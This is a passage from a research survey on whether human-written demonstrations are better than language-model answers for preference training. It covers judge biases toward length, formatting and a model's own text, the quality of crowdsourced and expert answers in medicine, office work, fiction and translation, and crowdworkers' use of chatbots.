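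People can also prefer one of two equally accurate answers. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026), participants read a human's and an AI's comments on the same texts. Sentence by sentence, they agreed with each about 72% of the time. Overall, 43.9% preferred the AI's comments and 23.4% preferred the human's, apparently because of style and structure.

Experts and lay readers may disagree about which answer is better. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), language models and writers from Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes imitated well-known authors in excerpts of up to 450 words. Readers compared the excerpts without knowing who wrote them. When the models had only instructions and a few examples, the reported odds ratios imply that MFA-trained readers chose the AI excerpt for its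 writing quality about a quarter of the time, and college-educated general readers about 57% of the time. After the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT on each author's complete works, both groups preferred the AI excerpts, with estimated probabilities of 58% and 70% respectively. The experts had apparently objected to the style of the earlier excerpts, which contained more clichés.

A polished story with a familiar plot and a rough but original one would probably divide readers. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) identifies a group of mostly lay readers who care most about readable, rich language. It also lists earlier studies with conflicting results. Average readers preferred AI text even to Shakespeare, while critics ranked stories by the novelist Patricio Pron above GPT-4's.

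Success at a task is sometimes easier to check. For example, we can test whether a spreadsheet formula returns the right result. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *JudgmentBench* that the outcome of a court case is a poorer test of a legal brief, because a strong brief can lose on bad facts and a weak one can win when the law clearly favours its side.

The best answer may also depend on the user. A tenant who asks for a one-line reply to a landlord doesn't want a thorough letter, even if a lawyer would rate the letter higher. Raters who see only the prompt have to guess what the tenant wanted.

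### Length and formatting

Asking the users removes that guesswork, but users also tend to prefer longer answers. In Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), people compared two anonymous answers in the middle of their own conversations with a chatbot. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than the other won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%.

A preference for longer answers isn't necessarily a bias, since a longer answer can contain more useful information. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) therefore divides quality into a part that doesn't depend on length, such as trustworthiness, and the amount of information, which does.

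*JudgmentBench* comes closer to separating quality from length. Practising lawyers compared legal documents that a model had written at three intended levels of quality, and they picked the higher level 66.9% of the time. The documents meant to be better were usually longer, so the researchers regenerated weaker ones to be longer than the better ones and had lawyers compare the new pairs. They estimate that about 66% of the lawyers' original margin above chance is associated with length, but they stress that some of that share may reflect real quality.

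*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) defines length bias, for comparisons where the correct choice is known, as a judge's accuracy when the better answer is longer minus its accuracy when the better answer is shorter. A judge that is right 80% of the time in the first case and 60% in the second has a length bias of 20 points. For spoken conversations, *MTalk-Bench* (2025) reports a length bias of 12.9 points in people and 17.3 points in language-model judges.

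*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) measured judges' bias using pairs in which neither answer deserved to win. In some pairs, the same content appeared in plain prose and in Markdown, with headings, bold text and lists. In others, one answer was a padded version of the other. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the Markdown or padded answer minus the share for the other answer, so an unbiased judge scores 0.

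| Judge | Markdown over plain prose | Longer over shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Two people who judged 30 of the formatting pairs chose Markdown only 57% of the time on average. The order of the answers had almost no effect, with a bias of at most 0.04. The five models disagree about length, so a correction that suits one judge can be wrong for another. Newer models may also behave differently.

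A judge can pick up such habits from a small amount of biased training data. *From Lists to Emojis* reports that less than 1% was enough to introduce a significant format bias. Authorship labels can bias a much larger share of the data.

### A model's own text, and text like it

A language model that usually picks its own answers may be biased, or its answers may be better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) separates the two possibilities by comparing the score a model gives its own answer with a trusted "gold" judgement of the same answer. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) instead uses questions with checkable answers, including mathematics problems on which exactly one of two answers was right. When Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer to these problems, that answer was right 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, the model still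 preferred it 86% of the time. Both figures are possible because the model's own answer was seldom the wrong one. For the same reason, a test of overall accuracy could easily miss the model's preference for its own wrong answers.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 models on pairs of answers of about equal quality. They measured how often each model chose its own answer whichever answer came first, then subtracted how often it consistently chose a designated answer when neither was its own. Eight models favoured their own answers, by up to 0.31, and nine favoured other models' answers, by up to 0.23. Two other language models judged which answers were equally good, so errors in their scores could explain some of the apparent bias.

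Whether judges favour machine text in general matters more for inverted pairs. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) collected blind ratings of 100 human and 100 AI stories for *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*. People gave the two groups nearly the same average score for creativity, 3.16 for the human stories and 3.27 for the AI ones. A language-model judge favoured the AI stories on all 11 qualities it rated, and it gave every AI story the maximum creativity score of 5, so no human story could score higher.

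One suspected cause is that judges prefer text they find easy to predict, and that the training which makes a model's writing more predictable also gives it this preference. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, followed two families of 7-billion-parameter models through training and found little sign that training has this effect on preference. The models' stories became more predictable, but when the models were asked which of two stories was better, none showed an estimated increase of even one percentage point in its preference for the more predictable one. The data can't rule out an increase of about 5 points for the most different pairs. Training did make the judges more sensitive to length and order. It also made one version of the question unreliable. When asked which text was "more creative", one judge preferred a story's words in scrambled order to the story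 itself 87% of the time.

### Agreeable and typical text

People rate answers higher when the tone is cheerful. Arena, whose website lets users compare anonymous chatbots, found that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. These figures come from ordinary use rather than an experiment, so the cheerful answers may also have been better in other ways.

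People may also prefer text that is typical, meaning close to what they have often read before. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, model a rater's score as

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \epsilon(x),$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's real usefulness, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a model trained only to predict text, and $\epsilon$ is noise. If $\alpha$ is positive, raters give extra credit to probable text. From a dataset of human ratings, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers with equal scores for correctness and compared their scores for helpfulness. They estimated $\alpha$ at 0.57 with one reference model and 0.65 with another. Equally correct answers can still differ in clarity, so part of this may be a preference for clear writing. Still, a bias towards probable text would favour model samples over most demonstrations,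 because a model mostly writes text that it finds probable.

### Why these biases don't average out

If style and quality are not linked, the longer or more cheerful of two answers from the same model is as likely to be better as worse, so a judge's preference for that style mostly adds noise. When pairs are labelled by who wrote each answer, the model's answer may have that style every time, and the judge's preference would then consistently favor the model.

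Suppose the model's answers are half a point worse than the demonstrations on average, and that the gap follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 point. The true inversion rate is 31%. Different judges would report different rates:

| Judge | Measured inversion rate |
|---|---|
| Random errors with a standard deviation of 1 point | 36% |
| Average of five such judges with independent errors | 32% |
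| Half a point extra for the model's style | 50% |
| Half a point extra for the human style | 16% |

Adding judges reduces random error but not a bias they all share. A shared bias can produce false inversions if it favors the model's style, or hide real ones if it favors the demonstrations' style. The judge in *Dynamic Noise Preference Optimization* may have hidden real inversions. OpenAI made both that judge, GPT-4o-mini, and the models that wrote UltraChat, so if the judge favored familiar text, the trained model's answers would have won less often.

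### Controls

Blinding a judge means hiding who wrote each answer. Language models also need blinding when they act as judges. In *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026), Claude rated one text 0.77 higher when the label named a rival model as its author. Even without labels, judges may recognize the source from the style. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025) found that annotators preferred human text when they could clearly identify it, and otherwise tended to prefer machine text. Asking judges to guess the author after they have chosen would show whether the blinding worked.

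Another control is to compare answers of similar length. *Blind to the Human Touch* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used human summaries of 95 to 105 words and asked models for about 100 words. Judges that were small language models still rarely chose the human summary. Nobody judged the quality of the summaries independently, so the models' versions may have been better. But length clearly isn't the only thing that matters to such judges. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), language models reviewing research papers preferred those written by language models, although these were shorter. When *Play Favorites* (2025) adjusted statistically for length, its estimates of judges' bias towards their own model family barely changed.

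Style-controlled scoring makes such adjustments for several features at once. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, add style to the Bradley–Terry model. Applied to a contest between a model and human writers, the method would estimate

$$P(\text{model's answer wins}) = \sigma(\Delta + \gamma^\top \phi),$$

where $\phi$ lists the differences in length and formatting, $\gamma$ gives their effects, and $\Delta$ is the model's remaining advantage when the styles are equal. An early version of the idea, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), raised the correlation between an automatic ranking and Chatbot Arena's human one from 0.94 to 0.98.

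Adjusting for length can remove part of a real improvement, because an explanation that makes an answer better also makes it longer. The adjustment is also less reliable for comparing models with people than for ranking chatbots. If nearly every model answer is longer than its demonstration, the data contain few pairs of equal length, so $\Delta$ is mostly a guess about pairs that nobody has judged.

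A panel of judges helps most if its members have different biases, so it should include people, preferably experts, and models from several developers. Every model should judge each pair of answers in both orders. Facts need a separate check against sources, because *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer et al., 2025) found that language-model judges' preferences did not correlate with measures of knowledge, safety and instruction following. In *Style Over Substance*, scoring accuracy separately from style improved language-model judges' evaluations but did not significantly improve crowdworkers' evaluations.

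Agreement between judges indicates how much we can rely on a verdict. In *JudgmentBench*, a lawyer's choice matched the majority of the other lawyers 66.2% of the time, although they generally saw different versions of the documents. For the prompted excerpts in the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues, agreement about writing quality was 0.41 among MFA-trained readers and 0.08 among general readers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The general readers favoured the AI excerpts on average, but one general reader's choice was a poor predictor of another's.

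### Reading a claim that a model beats people

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations, asks developers to state how many people took part in a human baseline, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they had. The following questions extend that list to comparisons of written answers:

- Who wrote the human answers? Beating crowdworkers is a different result from beating specialists.
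- How much time and pay did the writers get, and could they look things up? A rushed answer may be far below what the same person could do.
- Did the writers and the model get the same instructions, and is the model's answer a single sample or the best of several?
- Who judged, and in which sense of "better"? If the judge was a language model, was it related to the one under test?
- Could the judges tell who had written what?
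- How different were the answers in length, formatting and tone, and does the result hold among pairs where they were similar?
- Did anyone check the facts separately?
- How often did the judges agree, and how did the researchers count ties? "Equal or better" can make a model that mostly ties look like a winner.

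## How good crowdsourced and web-collected demonstrations are

Cheap demonstrations are either texts that people wrote for another purpose and researchers later collected from the web, or answers that people wrote on request, as volunteers or for a small fee. The best-documented failures involve web-collected text, and they have more to do with the text's original purpose than with people's writing ability.

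### Text written for another purpose

Reddit users often add a short summary to a long post and mark it "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read). In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned models on about 123,000 of these summaries, each 24 to 48 tokens long, as demonstrations. They then trained the models further against a reward model trained on paid labellers' comparisons. The labellers preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the Reddit users' own 61% of the time. They preferred those of a model ten times larger, trained only on the demonstrations, 43% of the time. With 6.7 billion parameters and the further training, they preferred the model's summaries about 65% of the time, even after an adjustment for length. If a preference dataset had marked the Reddit summaries as chosen and that last model's as rejected, the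 labellers would have disagreed with roughly two thirds of the pairs.

The labellers judged a summary by how well it served somebody who couldn't see the post, and the model had trained on their judgements. Reddit users, though, write their summaries for people who have the post in front of them. One user described his first ever date as a first date "after 3 years in a relationship", which is confusing unless you have read that he once had a girlfriend for three years but never took her on a date.

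News summaries have a similar problem. The CNN/Daily Mail dataset uses the two news sites' bullet-point highlights as its reference summaries. Stiennon and colleagues' labellers rated these highlights 5.54 out of 7 on average, and rated the first three sentences of the article 6.23. The three sentences were about 50% longer, but their length-adjusted score of 5.68 was still slightly higher. Journalists presumably wrote both texts, so the result can't show that people write worse than machines.

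The highlights lost by at least three points in 20 of the 143 comparisons. In 13 of these, they left out a key point, often because their author assumed that the reader had seen the headline. In 10, they contained information that wasn't in the article. These 20 cases account for about half a point of the gap, which is most of it.

Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, had crowdworkers rate summaries of 100 articles from the same dataset and 100 from XSUM, where the reference summary of each BBC article is its opening sentence. Three workers rated each summary. The table gives some of the XSUM results. Instruct Davinci is a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, and Pegasus is an older model fine-tuned on the references.

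| Source of the summary | Faithful to the article | Coherence (1–5) | Relevance (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM references | 37% | 4.13 | 3.00 |
| Pegasus | 57% | 4.73 | 3.85 |
| Instruct Davinci, no examples | 97% | 4.41 | 4.28 |
| Instruct Davinci, shown five references | 77% | 4.83 | 4.33 |

An opening sentence often gives a name or a figure that the rest of the article doesn't repeat, which probably explains the 37%. Putting five such references in the prompt made Instruct Davinci add unsupported details too, although its summaries also became more coherent. Pegasus did better than the references it was trained on. It wrote its summaries with beam search, which looks for a highly probable text, so it may have dropped some of the references' stray details, just as a low temperature removes scattered errors.

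Zhang and colleagues then paid freelance writers to summarize 100 of the articles. Instruct Davinci's summaries were rated only about as good as the freelancers'. Individual raters consistently preferred one or the other, perhaps because the model copied more from the article and the freelancers paraphrased more. The model's earlier large lead over "human" summaries had therefore come mostly from which human summaries it was compared with. But Instruct Davinci dates from 2022, and a current model might well beat the same freelancers.

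### Answers written to order

Paying people to write answers removes the mismatch of purpose but adds time pressure. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023), workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online jobs, read a medical abstract of about 400 words and summarized it in at least 100. The researchers paid them one dollar for what they estimated was four minutes' work. They also told the workers to write high-quality summaries and warned that somebody would inspect some of them.

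A worker who is paid a fixed sum per summary earns no more by spending ten minutes on it. Workers pasted text into 41 of the 46 summaries, often difficult phrases or whole stretches of the abstract. Pasting gives a model poor examples of how to summarize, though it is a sensible way for workers to avoid errors in a subject they don't know.

The best-known open datasets relied on voluntary contributions. According to *Does Instruction Tuning Make LLMs More Consistent?* (2024), about 5,000 employees of the software company Databricks wrote the roughly 15,000 examples in Dolly, and more than 13,500 volunteers contributed to OpenAssistant. Volunteers with such varied backgrounds will write in different styles. OpenAssistant's contributors also reviewed answers for spam, quality and whether they followed the guidelines. *Unleashing the Power of Data Tsunami* (2024), a survey of data selection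 methods, lists faults found in Dolly: inaccurate answers, vague or incomplete instructions, toxic language and grammatical errors.

Such a list doesn't show how common the faults are. Direct audits of Dolly, OpenAssistant and No Robots, another human-written set, are scarce, and there seems to be no published blind comparison of their answers with those of 2026 models. Researchers have examined machine-written data more closely. For *CoachLM* (Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2023), 17 language professionals reviewed about 4,900 examples from Alpaca, a dataset generated with GPT-3.5, and found 46.8% of them deficient. Reviewing the examples and rewriting the deficient ones took 129 person-days. A similar effort would cover about a third of Dolly.

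The 46.8% figure also depends heavily on the audit's criteria. The professionals had to improve any example that fell short on any of nine dimensions, including warmth and richness. Among the revised answers, the largest group (43.7%) mainly needed more explanation or breadth, while only 6.7% mainly needed factual errors or miscalculations corrected. By these criteria, many short but correct human answers would also count as deficient. Audits of conversation datasets raise a similar difficulty. In *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models* (2022), raters marked any content in human and machine replies that the supplied evidence didn't support, including opinions, feelings and personal experiences. Under that rule, raters would mark a person's mention of her own dog in a chat about dogs as unsupported.

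Liu and colleagues also provide a rare comparison between models and human-written reference answers, on 252 prompts about everyday applications such as email. Their published win rates imply that Llama 2's 13-billion-parameter chat model beat the human answer 55% of the time, tied 40% and lost 5%. Even the weak Alpaca model won more often than it lost, 26% to 18%.

PandaLM, the model that judged Alpaca's answers, seems to have been too lenient. It has 7 billion parameters and was trained on GPT-3.5's judgments. On another set of 150 prompts, it rated three quarters of Alpaca's answers as at least equal to references that a language professional had checked for quality. Three human reviewers gave Alpaca's answers to those prompts an average of 58.6 out of 100. The reviewers didn't score the references, which could have been mediocre too, but PandaLM more likely missed faults that the reviewers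 saw.

For the Llama 2 report (2023), Meta's researchers manually compared annotators' answers with samples from a model fine-tuned on such answers, using 180 examples, and found the samples often competitive. They then moved annotation effort from writing answers to comparing them. The finding doesn't show that the samples were usually better, and the people judging had built the model. Still, if a sample is about as good as a demonstration and costs almost nothing, it is hard to justify paying for more demonstrations of the same kind.

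Neither experience shows how good ordinary people's answers could be with more care. To get good comparisons, Stiennon and colleagues trained their labellers, answered their questions in a shared chat room, gave them feedback and dismissed the weakest. They considered spending as much labeller time on high-quality demonstrations but found it too expensive, so they never compared their models with one trained to imitate carefully written summaries.

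### When the human answer came from a model

A crowdworker can also paste the task into a chatbot. Veselovsky and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish ChatGPT's summaries of abstracts from older human summaries of the same abstracts, and estimated that a language model had helped to write 33% to 46% of the 46 summaries they collected from crowdworkers. The classifier labelled all five summaries that workers had typed without pasting as human, which is reassuring, but five is a small sample.

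The same group found nearly as much language model use on Prolific, a platform aimed at researchers. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) estimated that workers used language models for about a third of 168 summaries of abstracts in July 2023. In a second experiment with 720 workers, the estimate was 27.6% without countermeasures. It fell to 15.9% when the researchers asked workers not to use language models and showed the abstract as an image so that its text couldn't be copied.

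More recent measurements vary widely. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a five-minute survey about drones and privacy in the summer of 2025 and recorded what people copied and pasted. They suspected that 8% of 50 respondents on Prolific had used a language model, compared with 83.7% of 49 on MTurk. About 41% of the MTurk respondents had closely related internet addresses, so a few operators may account for many of the answers. Survey questions also give people less reason to seek help than a medical abstract does, and nobody knows for certain who wrote any of the answers. Zhang, Katoh and Pei (2025) compared answers to seven surveys from before 2022 with answers from after ChatGPT's release and found a significant rise in AI-generated text.

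Researchers don't always remove crowdsourced answers written by language models. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 100 researchers who had crowdsourced free text, 38 of them to train models. Of the 100, 44 had noticed such answers. Just over half of the 44 excluded them, and six kept them with no special treatment. The other 56 researchers may have received no such answers or may not have looked for them. Researchers with more than five years' experience of crowdsourcing noticed them more often.

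When a worker pastes in a language model's answer as a demonstration, it is wrongly labeled as human-written, but the label that marks it as the better answer in preference training may be more accurate. In the Prolific experiments, the summaries that the classifier attributed to a language model kept 40.1% of the abstracts' essential keywords, against 31.2% for those it attributed to people, and were much more alike. Suppose a third of the demonstrations are pasted, and the model in training beats 50% of those but 70% of the ones people wrote themselves. An audit would find an inversion rate (the share of demonstrations the model beats) of 63%, which understates how often the model beats the human writers. Removing the pasted answers would raise the rate to 70%, even though the dataset would then be more human.

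Measures to stop workers from using language models can also lower quality. Among the Prolific summaries that the classifier labeled human-written, those from workers whom the researchers had directly asked not to use a language model kept fewer keywords, though the classifier may have missed some machine-written summaries in the other groups. When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting on MTurk, they suspected fewer people of using language models, but 29.4% of the respondents gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policies.

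### Keeping the prompts and replacing the answers

If human answers are the weak part of a dataset, one remedy is to keep the human prompts and have a strong model answer them. Ma, Mizuki and colleagues (2025) did this in *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models*. They took about 454,000 opening messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and had Llama 3.1 405B write new answers. Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on these answers, scored 6.82 out of 10 on MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge. The same model scored 4.15 when trained on the original chatbot answers, even when another model had picked the best answer to each repeated prompt.

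However, the discarded answers came from 25 language models, not people. Most were written in 2023, so the gain shows that newer models write better training answers than older ones. To test whether model answers are better than human ones, someone would have to repeat the experiment with the prompts from Dolly or OpenAssistant, and compare models trained on the original human answers with models trained on the regenerated ones.

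Ma and colleagues do provide good evidence about prompts. They compared their data with Magpie, a family of datasets in which a model writes both the prompts and the answers. With the same model answering and the same number of examples, human prompts gave better results:

| Model that wrote the answers | Examples | Human prompts | Model-written prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 49,052 | 6.20 | 5.61 |
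| Gemma 2 27B | 200,000 | 6.50 | 5.82 |

The human prompts may have had an unfair advantage in the first comparison, because Ma and colleagues selected only about the highest-scoring tenth of their examples. In the second comparison, they had to keep nearly half, and the Magpie set had been through a similar filter, but the human prompts still led by just as much. People are apparently still a good source of questions, regardless of the quality of their answers.

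Human answers did better in two studies of factual errors. One of them, *Under the Surface* (2024), fine-tuned Llama 2 on 10,000 examples at a time. The human-written Dolly and Super-NaturalInstructions gave better results than two machine-written datasets, Self-Instruct and a cleaned version of Alpaca. A manual check of 50 test answers also found significantly more invented content after training on the machine-written data. But the datasets differed in their prompts as well as their answers, and the machine-written ones came from early models that made many mistakes.

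The other study is *DoG-Instruct* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), which examined datasets built backwards. A model reads a human-written document and guesses an instruction that the document could answer. For the DoG-Instruct dataset itself, a model also rewrites the useful parts of the document as an assistant's reply. The researchers had 50 examples from each dataset checked against evidence from search engines:

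| Dataset | Source of the answers | Follows the instruction | Has factual errors | Fluent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 94% | 22% | 92% |
| Evol-Instruct | GPT-3.5 | 94% | 18% | 94% |
| LongForm | human documents | 76% | 14% | 84% |
| Humpback (unofficial copy) | human documents | 48% | 12% | 62% |
| DoG-Instruct | human documents, rewritten | 96% | 12% | 96% |

With 50 examples, the difference between 22% and 12% is 11 errors against 6, which could easily be chance. Pooled, the three document-based datasets have 19 errors in 150 examples and the two model-written ones have 20 in 100, which is suggestive but not conclusive. Current models may also make fewer factual errors than GPT-4 did in 2023. The differences in the other columns are much larger. More than half of the Humpback answers didn't do what the instruction asked, which is unsurprising because the instruction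 was guessed from the answer.

Chen and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on each version of their data and had GPT-4 compare its answers with those of an older OpenAI model. The model trained on the rewritten documents won 53.1% of its comparisons, while the one trained on the unchanged documents won 5.9%. Some of that gain may reflect GPT-4's bias toward long answers in an assistant's style, since the answers of the model trained on rewritten documents averaged 1,149 tokens. But the rewriting added few factual errors, if any, so a developer with accurate but badly worded human text can improve the wording and keep the facts.

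## How good experts' demonstrations are

A developer can pay doctors, lawyers or translators to write better demonstrations than crowdworkers do. This prevents inverted pairs only if the experts write better answers than the model being trained. Researchers have compared experts with models in medicine, office work, literary writing and translation. They used the experts' answers to evaluate models, not to train them, so the results are only indirect evidence about the inversion rate in a set of expert demonstrations.

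### Doctors' answers

In May 2025, OpenAI released HealthBench, a set of 5,000 realistic medical conversations. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, 262 doctors from 60 countries worked on it, and it has about 48,000 criteria for scoring answers. GPT-4.1 scores the answers, and its scores match doctors' scores about as closely as doctors' scores match each other.

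When OpenAI had doctors write answers, those who worked unaided scored lowest. Doctors who started from the answers of September 2024 models improved them. By April 2025, GPT-4.1 and o3 scored higher than the doctors, and doctors' edits no longer improved the models' answers.

Suppose a developer had paired each edited answer with the model's draft and labelled the edited one as chosen. Training on the 2024 pairs would have pushed the model towards better answers on average, while training on the 2025 pairs would mostly have taught it the doctors' style. The doctors may still have had something to contribute in 2025, because a doctor who deletes one dangerous recommendation and three useful tips may lower an answer's score while making it safer.

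Doctors also helped set the standard that their answers failed to meet. Listing what a good answer should contain is easier than fitting it all into one answer, and OpenAI points out that doctors don't normally write chat-style replies to medical questions.

A successor, HealthBench Professional, came out in April 2026. It covers work that clinicians do themselves, such as documentation and medical research, and the doctors had unlimited time and access to the web. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* gives these scores:

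| Source of the answers | Score | Lead over the doctors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 | +15.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 | +4.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 | +3.3 |
| GPT-5 | 46.2 | +2.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 45.9 | +2.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 | +0.1 |
| Doctors | 43.7 | – |
| Grok 4.2 | 36.1 | −7.6 |

Only the clinical version of ChatGPT is far ahead of the doctors. OpenAI built the test and ran it on its own models, which is a reason for caution. But the choice of conversations probably put the models at a disadvantage. About a third came from sessions in which doctors looked for the models' weaknesses, and OpenAI overrepresented the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5. On ordinary questions, the doctors might have been further behind.

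Scores like these can miss some of what doctors contribute. In *Editing with AI* (2025), doctors liked the polished language of model drafts but often had to make them shorter, simpler and more conversational for patients. Doctors also differ a good deal from each other. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026) estimates that using one clinician's reply as a draft for another would save only 24% of the editing. The best model drafts would save 25% to 26%, so they were about as close to a clinician's own reply as a colleague's would be. A model trained on one doctor's replies therefore learns many choices that another doctor would not have made.

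### Professionals' documents

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested models on office work from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned real pieces of their work into tasks, each with a request, often reference files, and a finished product such as a report or spreadsheet. Other experts in the same occupation then compared the professional's product with a model's, without labels showing which was which. Each comparison took over an hour on average.

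On the 220 tasks that OpenAI published, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. Win rates had risen quickly, from 12.5% for GPT-4o to 39.0% for GPT-5. In OpenAI's later results, the best model won or tied roughly 74% of its comparisons. The figures for the best models include ties, so they are upper limits on how often the experts judged the model's work to be better.

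When the professional won, the margin was often small. Patwardhan and colleagues had more experts review the tasks that GPT-5 had lost. These experts rated the model's work as bad or catastrophic in 29% of their ratings, and thought it should have won in 23%. In the remaining 48% or so, they found it acceptable but weaker than the professional's. Nobody rated how bad the professionals' losing work was, so we can't tell whether the average gap in quality favoured the people or the models.

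Some of the professionals' lead came from faults that were easy to fix. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors, and over half of its PDFs contained stray black squares. Prompting it to check its files removed the squares and raised its win rate by 5 percentage points.

Professionals also had more substantial advantages. Models did worst against them on the tasks that took longest. GPT-5 also did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the prompts to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data or how to approach the problem. It struggled to work out the missing context, which professionals routinely have to do.

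GDPval leaves out work that depends on extensive tacit knowledge, private data, proprietary software or conversations with other people. These omissions make it a poor guide to whether a model could do somebody's job. They matter less for judging how good experts' demonstrations are, because a typical training prompt also has to contain everything needed for the answer, and a written demonstration can't show strengths such as knowing which client to call.

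Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, object to choosing tasks by an industry's share of GDP, and think a benchmark should concentrate on fields where the best models are most valuable. Their benchmark covers eleven such fields, including chip design, cybersecurity and quantitative trading, and the best model scored 12% when they released it in November 2026. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, criticize GDPval by name for the same reason. They are promoting a rival product, and the 12% score doesn't measure how often a model's work beats a person's. But if specialists can do these tasks, their demonstrations would still be far better than any model's answers, and few of the pairs would be inverted.

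More recent GDPval scores don't show how often models would beat professionals. Artificial Analysis, which runs its own version of the test, ranks Claude Opus 5.5 first with 1866 points, ahead of Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. These are Elo ratings, which use the difference between two models' points to estimate how often one would beat the other. A 10-point lead means winning about 51% of the time.

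### Trained writers

Changing only the model can change whether experts write better than it does. In the experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues, covering 50 well-known authors, fine-tuning reversed the MFA-trained readers' preference for the trained writers' excerpts. The change was larger when these readers judged how well an excerpt captured the author's style than when they judged its quality. The odds ratios imply that they chose the AI excerpt about 29% of the time before fine-tuning, compared with an estimated 74% afterwards. Among general readers, the AI excerpt's share rose from about 51% to 80%.

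Chakrabarty and colleagues fine-tuned models for 30 of the authors. With both groups of readers pooled, 28 of the 30 models won more than half of their comparisons on writing quality, 21 of them by a statistically significant margin. Training on more of an author's text didn't make the model noticeably better. The median cost of imitating an author was $81, about 0.3% of what the writers would have charged for a novel-length manuscript. That excludes the work of turning the model's output into a publishable book.

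If the writers' excerpts had been the demonstrations in a preference dataset, then by the MFA-trained readers' judgements of quality, about a quarter of the pairs would have been inverted with the prompted models and 58% with the fine-tuned ones. Both figures would have been higher by general readers' judgements. An inversion rate therefore depends on the demonstrations, the model and the judge, and it can become outdated even if the dataset doesn't change.

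Fine-tuning on books by Nobel laureates and Booker Prize winners enabled the models to beat less established writers who were imitating those authors. Nobody tested whether a model could beat the authors themselves. A matching objective doesn't prevent a model trained on the best writers from surpassing merely good ones, because the model's ceiling depends on whose text it imitates.

In interviews for *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), many writers who learned that they had preferred AI text in a blind comparison came to value writing for its process and intention. People who hold this view have a reason to label the human text as preferred, however well the model writes.

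### Professional translators

WMT, an annual conference on machine translation, has professional agencies translate its test texts. Annotators then mark the errors in human and machine translations and usually score each passage from 0 to 100. The human translation was in the top group for 7 of 11 language pairs in 2024 (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*), but only 6 of 15 in 2025 (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*). The two years differ in their languages and agencies, and the 2025 organizers deliberately chose harder texts. Still, human translations from English into Czech and Russian fell from the top group to the third group.

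The results varied greatly between languages in 2025:

| From English into | Human translation | Best system | Systems with a higher score than the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 | 0 |
| Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 | 0 |
| Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 | 0 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 77.0 | 0 |
| Ukrainian | 87.3 | 90.3 | 6 |
| Czech | 84.5 | 88.7 | 3 |
| Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 | 10 |
| Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 | 9 |

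Icelandic has few speakers and little text to learn from, and there the translators had a clear lead. For Egyptian Arabic, GPT-4.1 came close to the human score, but many other systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety, and several scored below 5. A model with that fault needs Egyptian translators' demonstrations even though a better model exists. (Lack of data doesn't guarantee good human translations, though. For Maasai, the human translation scored 9.6 and the best system 9.8.)

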